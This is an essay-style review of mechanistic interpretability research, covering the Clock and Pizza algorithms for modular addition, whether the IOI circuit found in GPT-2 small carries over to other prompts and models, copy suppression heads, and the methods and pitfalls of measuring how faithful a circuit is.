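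Studying a narrow task in a real model may also be no better than studying a toy model. In an online discussion, a researcher at Redwood Research doubted that the IOI study was much more interesting than training a small model on IOI sentences and interpreting that. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, this researcher thought the exact IOI task was a poor example of what GPT-2 small usually has to do. Another participant leaned towards the toy model because language models appear to pack many features into the same neurons, so an explanation based on one kind of sentence may be misleading. That risk is lower with a toy model, since researchers can study it on everything it was trained to do.

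### The clock and the pizza

When researchers can check a complete answer, they can also more easily find where it stops applying. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They named the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 7 lies towards 8 o'clock, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints fall on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example,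 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 6 and 12, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 6.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it was 32.8% accurate, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. A Clock network with three circles was 100% accurate.

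Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its attention heads. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply, whereas ordinary feed-forward neurons are enough for the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened attention by blending it with a version that weights every position equally. Below a certain attention strength, networks learned the Pizza instead of the Clock, and wider networks switched with less weakening. Zhong and colleagues' standard one-layer transformer used the Clock, so Nanda and colleagues' account of their main network still holds.

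The result weakens some of the evidence for such accounts. Both algorithms use circles, so finding circles in a network does not show which one it has learned. A wrong explanation can also score fairly high. In a Pizza network reduced to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is well above 75%, but in one of their additional networks, trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosine formula explained only 64%, so that network may have been doing something different.

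Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. By a strict test, only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Many of the networks tested had weakened attention, so these figures don't show how common circles are in ordinary transformers.

Networks that follow the same general method can still differ in the details. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, four networks learned addition modulo 113 from different random starting weights. One used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. The proposed formula explained at least 95% of the variance in their logits, but only 46–68% for the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, where the order of operations matters. Reviewers can therefore reasonably ask for a toy model analysis to be repeated on more networks, which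 takes little compute.

### Toy models since 2025

Grokking remains a standard test case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still describes it as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. This reflects well on the 2023 paper, but it also means that more than three years later nobody has demonstrated them as thoroughly in a realistic model.

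The survey also covers a later explanation, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. This theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising when trained further on too little data. But weight decay may not fully explain grokking outside arithmetic, since networks trained on real-world classification data can grok even when the size of their weights is outside the expected range.

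Theorists still use modular addition because they can test exact predictions on it. A theorem from 2025 describes how similar features in a two-layer network push each other apart during training. When researchers tested it on five networks learning addition modulo 71, the predicted direction was correct for about 87% of the most similar pairs of features at training pass 50 and for 98.5% by pass 300.

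## Does a circuit found in one small model hold in others?

Repeating an analysis on more networks is easy when each network is trained only to do addition. It takes much more work with language models, so many case studies cover a single model, usually a small one. Reviewers may object that the circuit might fail on other prompts for the same task, be missing from other models of about the same size, or provide little evidence about much larger models.

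In GPT-2 small, the attention heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit carry over well to some new prompts, but the published description of what they do doesn't fit those prompts. Researchers have found similar kinds of heads in other models with up to a few billion parameters, but they disagree about how much each kind matters. There is little evidence about much larger models.

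### What would count as the same circuit?

Sean Trott, who studies the behaviour of language models and the mechanisms behind it, describes the problem from a reviewer's side. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines receiving a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of Pythia-14m. (Pythia is a family of open language models that differ in size but learned from the same data.) Which part of that result should hold anywhere else? It can't be the head numbers, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. If someone retrained the same model from different random weights, another head could end up with the job. Something more abstract has to match, and Trott proposes five candidates:

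| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job, so that removing either has a similar effect on its model's behaviour |
| Developmental | appear at similar points in training |
| Positional | sit in similar layers, in absolute terms or relative to the model's depth |
| Relational | have a similar internal structure and similar links to other components |
| Configurational | share deeper properties, such as their location in the space of possible weights |

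Trott considers the functional axis the most important. Induction heads generalize along most of the axes, since they appear in many models at similar stages of training and similar relative depths.

Trott tested the scheme on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, in four sizes of Pythia from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. Within each size, the heads emerged at nearly the same time in every seed. Timing was also similar across sizes, though larger models developed the heads earlier and faster. The heads' positions matched less well. These results are encouraging, but Trott chose previous-token heads because they are so simple that most models were likely to have them. He also measured only where the heads attend, and did not remove them to see what they do.

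### Other prompts

The cheapest test keeps the model and changes the prompt. The three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI discards any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names do. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on GPT-2 small with 200 prompts that repeat both names, by adding a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. The model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. They also tried prompts that mention "Mary" three times, and measured the average logit difference for the full model and for the original circuit on its own:

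| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the full model on the new prompts, whereas a faithful circuit would have got worse along with the model. This happened because researchers test a circuit by replacing every path outside it with an average. The original prompts repeat only "John", so the circuit includes the paths that carry the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such paths for "Mary". The new prompts also repeat "Mary", which confuses the full model, and the test cuts off that second "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. It results from isolating the circuit and does not happen in the intact model.

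They then used path patching to find the circuits that GPT-2 small actually uses on these prompts. These circuits had the same 26 heads as the original, but its 110 connections grew by 10 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The enlarged circuits reproduced about 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. One of the Previous Token heads seems to help select between the two repeated names. It attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

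Nainani and colleagues concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a statement about the heads. But the three-step algorithm that the IOI paper used to explain what the heads were doing predicts failure on prompts where the model mostly succeeds. A reviewer who had asked for tests on prompts with two repeated names would have exposed this, and the tests would have taken little work.

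A larger test found more failures. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box. Some variants changed the syntax, for example from active to passive. Others added people to the sentence or replaced names with single letters. For each variant they found a circuit automatically from 600 prompts, and then tested it on another variant of the same task. They did this for 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

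| | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks and models | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| IOI in GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |

These counts may make circuits look more fragile than they are. Rai and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness was larger than statistical noise, so a slight loss counts the same as a severe one. Some losses were severe, however. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Rai and colleagues also define circuits as sets of connections, and Nainani and colleagues had already shown that connections can change while the heads stay the same. The two studies are therefore compatible, but together they make it hard to assume that one template represents a whole task.

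Adding more varied prompts to a single dataset does not solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with box prompts and ran the search on Llama, they got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both. Pooling more kinds of prompt to answer a reviewer could therefore hide the differences the reviewer was worried about, while testing each kind separately would reveal them.

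### Other models of similar size

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the IOI circuit in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B learned from different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 7 billion parameters but activates only some of them at a time. Xu picked out candidate heads by where they attend, using the types that Wang and colleagues had described. Xu then replaced each group's output with its average and measured how often the model still gave the right name as its top answer. A different group turned out to matter most in each model:

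| Model | Accuracy before | Most damaging group to remove | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | Previous Token | −82 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-Inhibition | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | Name Mover | −18 |

Removing the S-Inhibition heads in OLMo or the Name Movers in OLMoE usually did much more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. In Pythia, however, removing the Name Mover candidates raised accuracy by 7 points. Xu concluded that the method for finding a circuit carries over between models but the particular circuit does not.

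The models may have more in common than this suggests. Removing the S-Inhibition candidates lowered Pythia's accuracy by 33 points, almost the same as in OLMo. In OLMoE it left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. So these heads appear to matter in all three models, and Xu's ranking partly reflects the decision to rank by accuracy. If Pythia has backup heads, as GPT-2 small does, a small effect from removing the Name Movers also does not show that the model normally works without those heads. The ranking may instead overstate the role of Previous Token heads, since many computations may depend on them and removing them could damage much more than IOI.

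Xu's figures for GPT-2 small are also puzzling. Xu reports that the model prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts and concludes that it cannot do the task, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it almost always prefers the right name. Nainani and colleagues measured nearly the same logit difference as Wang and colleagues, which supports the higher figure. Xu's prompts or code probably differ in some way that matters for GPT-2 small, and until someone identifies that difference, Xu's result is weak evidence against the IOI paper.

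Xu repeated the experiment on three more tasks, which gave 12 combinations of task and model, and reports that no two had both the same main group of heads and a similar effect size. The claim depends on effect size because Previous Token heads were the main group in OLMoE on all three new tasks. Still, Xu's results show that finding heads with the expected attention pattern in another model does not establish that the model relies on them as GPT-2 small does.

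### Larger models

The best evidence that circuits hold in larger models comes from a NeurIPS paper, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). They traced the circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. Name Mover heads emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size, at about the time the model learned indirect object identification (IOI) or just before.

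Individual heads did not always keep their jobs. In Pythia-160m, one head became a Name Mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took its place. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the IOI circuit contributed. For example, they compared the damage from cutting the S-Inhibition Heads' input to the Name Movers with the damage from cutting the input of every earlier head. The steps they measured generally accounted for more than half of the possible damage, and these shares stayed stable as individual heads came and went. They were also high in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million model never learned the task.)

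Pythia-160m's circuit has no Duplicate Token Heads, although the larger models' circuits do. The heads that lower a name's score work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, because there they mostly lower the wrong name's score. In Trott's terms, the circuits match well in function, development and structure, and less well in the details of their parts.

Xu's finding that Pythia 1B does better without its Name Mover candidates is hard to reconcile with the result from Tigges and colleagues. Tigges and colleagues chose heads by their causal effect as well as their behaviour and measured the logit difference, whereas Xu chose heads by attention alone and measured accuracy. Running both methods on the same Pythia model would show whether those choices explain the disagreement.

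Tigges and colleagues acknowledged limits to how far their results generalize. All their models came from one family and shared the same training data and design. They chose tasks that small models can learn, and thought that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. They also left the two largest Pythia models (6.9 and 12 billion parameters) out of the circuit analysis because of the cost.

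A later paper, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), tries to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. Its method learns which components of the two models correspond, starting from the importance of each component in the smaller one. Across six tasks and two model families, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more so than circuits found directly in the larger model. The method worked best from Llama-3 1B to 3B and less well across bigger gaps in size or with Qwen-2.5 models. It therefore seems safer to assume that a circuit carries over to a modestly larger model than to a much larger one, though even that depends on the model family.

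The largest model in this group of studies is Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. They examined how Chinchilla finds the letter that goes with the answer, rather than how it knows the answer. Only the largest version could match answers to letters. When required to give a letter, the 70-billion-parameter model got 68% of questions right, while the 7-billion-parameter model got 26%, which is close to guessing.

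Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, but on multiple-choice questions 32 heads and 13 feed-forward sublayers accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the question they came from. Some of the 32 are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. The researchers thought these heads might pick out the nth item in a list. A much simpler version of the heads' attention worked as well as the original on questions labelled A to D, but recovered only a third to a half of the effect when the labels were random capital letters. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

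Lieberum and colleagues used existing methods to find the last stage of a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, although a full explanation was harder. They could not test whether a circuit from a small model holds in a large one, because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task. A reviewer who asks for a larger model should therefore specify whether they doubt the method or the finding, since Lieberum and colleagues' result helps only with the method. The 2026 tests by Xu and by Rai and colleagues also leave open whether small-model circuits hold at 70 billion parameters, because their largest model has 8 billion.

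### Copy suppression, from one head to a "motif"

The published versions of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) show how authors can move from a claim about one model to a claim about many. In October 2023, the paper described what a single attention head in GPT-2 small does. The head was one of the IOI circuit's two Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the right answer.

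They explain this odd behaviour by noting that early layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict words that have already appeared, so they complete "All's fair in love and" with "love". The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. The head does the same in IOI, even though the word the model is about to copy is the right one.

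To measure how much of the head this explains, the researchers deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{CS}}$, with the change when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average, $D_{\text{mean}}$:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%$$

The researchers calculated this figure on ordinary web text, so the study addresses the doubt about prompts far better than one built on a single template. The figure depends on the measure, however. In an appendix to the 2024 version, the researchers get 45% when they use the absolute change in loss instead. They also report that the same kind of deletion preserves more than half the effect of many other heads.

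The 2023 version left the doubt about other models mostly to its appendices. The 2024 version of *Copy Suppression*, published at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, brings it forward:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in the title | "an Attention Head" | "a Motif in Language Model Attention Heads" |
| Opening of the abstract | One head in GPT-2 small | An algorithm that heads in large language models carry out |
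| Share of the GPT-2 head explained | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Evidence from other models | Appendices, including GPT-2 Medium and Pythia | Main text, with models as large as Pythia-6B, and an appendix on Llama-2 7B and 13B |
| Admitted gap | No mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models | The same |

Part of the change is in where the evidence appears. The 2023 version already had a graph in its appendix comparing heads from several model families, and the 2024 version has a similar graph in the main text. It shows that heads which suppress the right name in IOI also tend to suppress the continuation of a repeated random sequence. This is good evidence that one general tendency underlies two behaviours that look task-specific, but weaker evidence that the heads work the same way internally, which the researchers had established in detail only for GPT-2 small.

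In new experiments, McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in both Llama-2 models, but with weaker effects than in smaller models. On IOI, they did not see the division found in smaller models between heads that make the correct name more likely and heads that make it less likely. They took this to suggest that larger models perform IOI in a qualitatively different way. This is the most direct evidence so far against extending the IOI circuit to larger models, though it rests on the heads' direct effects rather than a full search for a circuit.

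Reviewers may have prompted the new emphasis, since it answers the objection that the paper covers only one small model, but no source here makes that connection. The 2024 paper does not explain the new title, and McDougall, Conmy and Rushing do not mention reviewers in their blog post about the project. They already mention larger models there as a direction for future work, so they could have added the experiments on their own initiative. A 2023 NeurIPS listing for *Copy Suppression* still has the one-head title, which helps to date the change.

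Other researchers have since supported the general idea. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a 2025 reproducibility study, examined heads that seem to favour true facts over false statements in the prompt. It concluded that these heads suppress copying in general, because strengthening them can also suppress correct facts. It also found that the heads' behaviour depends on the subject matter and is more specialised in larger models, so "motif" better describes a group of similar mechanisms than a single fixed one.

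Rushing and Nanda, who also worked on Copy Suppression, planned their next paper, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), around several models. It studies self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that researchers have removed, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from models of various families and sizes and tested the models on the full range of training text. Self-repair occurred across these models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Testing several models preempts the objection that a result comes from only one model, but the paper studies a broad phenomenon instead of working out one complete circuit in every model.

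### What a single case can prove

Authors who have studied only one model can reply that one case is enough to prove that something exists. Nanda defended the IOI paper this way, and McDougall and colleagues made a similar argument at the end of their 2023 paper. They conceded that they did not understand copy suppression in larger models, but argued that their work still shows that researchers can explain a component in detail across a broad range of text.

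A result from one model can be enough to disprove a general assumption. The IOI paper found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when other heads are removed, so removing a component doesn't always show how important it is. That would be true even if no other model had backup heads. Similarly, one successful analysis of Chinchilla is enough to show that activation patching can work in a 70-billion-parameter model.

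This reply does not justify claims about what is common or typical. One model cannot show that language models generally perform IOI with Name Movers, or that a larger model is likely to do so. Wang and colleagues hoped their findings would apply elsewhere, but evidence for that had to come from later work on Pythia, and the Llama-2 results now count against it for larger models. The reply also does not excuse weak evidence about the one model studied. For instance, S2 Hacking is real in the isolated IOI circuit, but it would be wrong to take it as proof that GPT-2 small works that way.

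A successful case can also be unusually favourable. In their blog post, McDougall and colleagues said they had found no other head as clean as the one they explained. Their result shows that at least one head can be explained in detail, but not whether most can. That was enough to support the 2023 title, which refers only to "an Attention Head". The 2024 title makes a claim about language models, so a reviewer would have been right to ask for evidence from several of them.

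## How should the quality of a circuit be measured?

Even a claim about a single model needs evidence that the proposed circuit accounts for the model's behaviour. Authors usually give that evidence as a score, but scores depend heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit reproduced 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in their own test. In later tests the figure was sometimes 50% or 22%, and sometimes above 100%. Reviewers therefore have better reason to ask how authors arrived at a score than to insist on a particular value.

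### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Most researchers still start from the three criteria in the IOI paper. A circuit should match the model's average logit difference (faithfulness), keep matching it when researchers remove the same heads from both (completeness), and contain no useless heads (minimality). Formally, a circuit $C$ is minimal if, for every head $v$ in it, there is at least one set $K$ of its other heads for which

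$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \rvert$$

is large, where $F$ is the average logit difference and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$.

The set $K$ accounts for spare mechanisms. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone. If a circuit includes both, removing any single head changes nothing because the other mechanism still does the task, so every head looks useless. The definition avoids this by letting the researcher remove the spare mechanism before testing the head.

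A more thorough search makes the completeness test harder to pass and the minimality test easier. Completeness has to hold for every set of heads in the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million sets, so a researcher who checks only a few will probably find no problem. Wang and colleagues found the large gaps in their circuit only when they built sets head by head to make the gap as big as possible. Minimality needs only one suitable set for each head, so every extra set a researcher tries is another chance to pass. Because a claim of completeness means little unless the authors looked for failures, a reviewer should ask how they chose their sets.

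### What an average can hide

One of the IOI paper's ICLR reviewers objected to its use of the mean logit difference. A small example shows why the choice matters:

| | Full model | Circuit | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model and the circuit have the same average logit difference, so the circuit is perfectly faithful by the IOI paper's definition. But on each prompt the circuit is off by 3, which is as large as the model's logit difference, and on the second prompt it gives both names the same logit. Chan defended the mean by arguing that nobody needs to explain noise. That is reasonable when the errors are small and erratic, but not when they are as large as the effect being explained.

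The real IOI circuit has some of this problem. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders calculated the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers on each prompt. The shares for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it.

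The same division makes the order of averaging important. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit when they averaged the percentages instead.

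Errors can also cancel within a single prompt, and even the mean absolute error doesn't detect this. The IOI circuit includes heads that lower the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Suppose the heads that raise it add 5 and the heads that lower it subtract 1.5, which leaves 3.5. A circuit with only 70% of the positive contribution and none of the negative also gets 3.5, so it would score 100% despite two large omissions. This may be why Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit, which left out the negative and backup heads, came closer to the model's average than their full circuit did.

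Chan's warning about percentages concerned a circuit with a loss of 2.6, which recovered 93.7% of the improvement from random guessing (10) to the full model (2.1) but might be no better than a far smaller model. The percentage also depends on the starting point. If the comparison were with a crude predictor whose loss is 5, the same circuit would recover only 83%:

$$\frac{5 - 2.6}{5 - 2.1} \approx 0.83$$

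The remaining gap of 0.5 doesn't depend on that choice. It means the circuit typically gives the right token about 61% as much probability as the model does, since $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. Authors who report a percentage should also give the raw losses, and ideally the loss of a smaller model.

### Causal scrubbing

All these scores measure whether a set of components is enough for the task, but they don't test what the authors think each component does. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the names of their Induction Heads and Name Movers, the circuit would still have scored 87%. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that also tests those interpretations.

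The researcher first specifies what information each component carries. Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and the third number is irrelevant. A's output should carry the same information on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Replacing A's output on one input with its output on the other should therefore leave the network's answer unchanged. B's outputs are not interchangeable here, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. The researcher replaces anything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value from a random input.

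The algorithm works backwards from the network's output and makes all the permitted replacements together. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before. Redwood Research expressed the result as a percentage, where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random.

On a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, hypotheses about parts of the mechanism scored 88% and 84%, and the combined hypothesis scored 72%. On induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple hypothesis scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the hypothesis, largely by letting information flow along extra routes. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one important component permits no replacements and scores 100%. These percentages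 can't be compared unless the hypotheses are about equally specific.

The zero point is also generous, which makes a score sound better than the performance it measures. The bracket network had a loss of 0.0003, so its loss when an answer is wrong is about 8. If half the sequences were balanced, shuffling the answers would produce an average loss of at least 4. A score of 72% would then leave a loss above 1.1, which is worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. The altered network could still give the right answer more often than a coin toss, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes severely.

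Alexandre Variengien, one of the IOI authors, later applied causal scrubbing to their circuit in two versions:

| What the hypothesis allowed | Logit difference kept | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's heads, plus any feed-forward sublayer along the way | 50% | 57 points |
| Only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, with tighter limits on what the Name Movers receive | 22% | 64 points |

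The first version is the fairer test of the paper, because the paper made no claims about the feed-forward sublayers. Even so, 50% is far below 87%, and the spread is very wide. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, the altered model would prefer the wrong name about a fifth of the time in the first version and more than a third of the time in the second. The heads carry much of the relevant information, but the published diagram of how they interact leaves a lot out.

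Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. It also misses the kind of cancellation described above, where a hypothesis ignores components that work against the right answer. And replacing two related values independently can remove noise that lowered the network's performance, which makes an incomplete hypothesis look better than it is.

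Causal scrubbing never became standard. In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, its co-author Buck Shlegeris gave three likely reasons: it is a nuisance to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers were not very focused on checking whether their explanations are faithful. Another researcher replied that it had worked fairly well on toy models, and that the explanation of modular addition had held up. The method can also be slow, because in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. After a few months, one of its developers said they were unsure what a score of 20% or 50% meant, though a score of 95% would have made an explanation seem basically correct. Reviewers can therefore hardly use a middling score as a pass mark.

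### The score depends on how researchers remove the rest

Part of the drop from 87% to 50% may come from a different ablation method. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with average values, whereas causal scrubbing takes values from other individual inputs. Miller and colleagues identified six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, including which values to substitute and whether to replace whole components or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

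They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit:

| Change in the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from individual prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Replace heads at every position in the text, not just those outside the circuit's specified positions | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |

Some combinations produced scores below 0% and others above 100%. The combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis tests specific connections at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100%. A score that high means the isolated circuit separates the names more strongly than the full model does, so it is not a success.

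The order of the names also affects the score. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored higher on sentences that begin with the repeated name, like "John and Mary ... John", than on sentences that begin with the other name. Rai and colleagues later got a similar pattern with circuits that they found automatically, whichever kind of sentence they used to find them. A circuit found on sentences that began with the name to be predicted scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences that began with the repeated name. A circuit found on sentences that began with the repeated name scored 0.12 on those and −0.25 on the other kind. Authors could therefore raise a score just by changing the mix of sentences.

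Miller and colleagues used a tiny artificial transformer to show why there is often no single correct ablation method. The transformer calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. This connection counts as part of the circuit if ablation sets its value to zero, because that destroys the position information and breaks the program, but not if ablation swaps in the value from another input, which changes nothing.

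This had already misled researchers. An earlier study treated the circuit defined by zero ablation as the true one and judged three automatic methods against it, even though all three relied on swapped values. Each method appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit using swapped values and applied every method to connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

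The same applies when GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences isolates how the model chooses between names, while zero ablation can also reveal the parts that lead it to expect a name. Both methods are valid, but a paper should state which it uses as part of what it claims to explain. A reviewer who asks authors to justify the method is therefore asking about the claim itself. If a paper defines its circuit as a set of connections, the test should remove connections too, as Miller and colleagues recommend.

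### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit's score is easier to interpret when readers know what an arbitrary circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues based a set of statistical tests on this comparison in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which NeurIPS accepted. They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into artificial transformers and four that researchers had found in trained models. Those four covered IOI, induction, completing Python documentation, and choosing a later year in phrases like "from 1973 to 19".

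Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit. The built-in circuits fitted the ideal well, but the others mostly did not:

| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Circuits from trained models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the model on about half the prompts and fall short on the rest | None |
| Independence | Leave nothing behind, when removed, that still tracks the model's performance | Induction |
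| Minimality | Contain only connections that matter more than ones added at random | Induction, Python documentation |

The equivalence test is a poor standard for reviewers. It counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while the circuit in the earlier example, which scored 6 and 0 where the model scored 3 and 3, would pass. The minimality test is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' test had found every head useful, but it was easier to pass and did not examine individual connections.

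The IOI circuit did better in the comparison with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits at each size by tracing paths from the model's input to its output. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. That makes sense if a few connections are essential, since even a very large random circuit will usually miss one of them. The result is good evidence that Wang and colleagues found something real, even though their circuit failed all three ideal tests.

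The researchers also removed each circuit and measured the damage to the rest of the model. For IOI, when they substituted values from altered prompts, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they substituted zeros. They attributed the odd result to how they had built the altered prompts, and warned against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal does.

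*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, now includes random controls among its six kinds of evaluation. It compares a circuit with random ones of the same size:

$$z = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}{\sigma_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $y_{\text{circuit}}$ is the circuit's score, and $\bar{y}_{\text{rand}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random circuits' scores. The toolkit also offers a control made of the connections with the largest weights. A large $z$ is impressive only if the random circuits could plausibly have scored well. Connections picked at random from across a network may not link its input to its output, which makes them easy to beat, so Shi and colleagues' random paths are a better control.

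### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that beats random circuits may not be the only good one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, ICLR 2025) looked for other good circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

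They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, and an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and accepts either case. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, in 159 different ways altogether.

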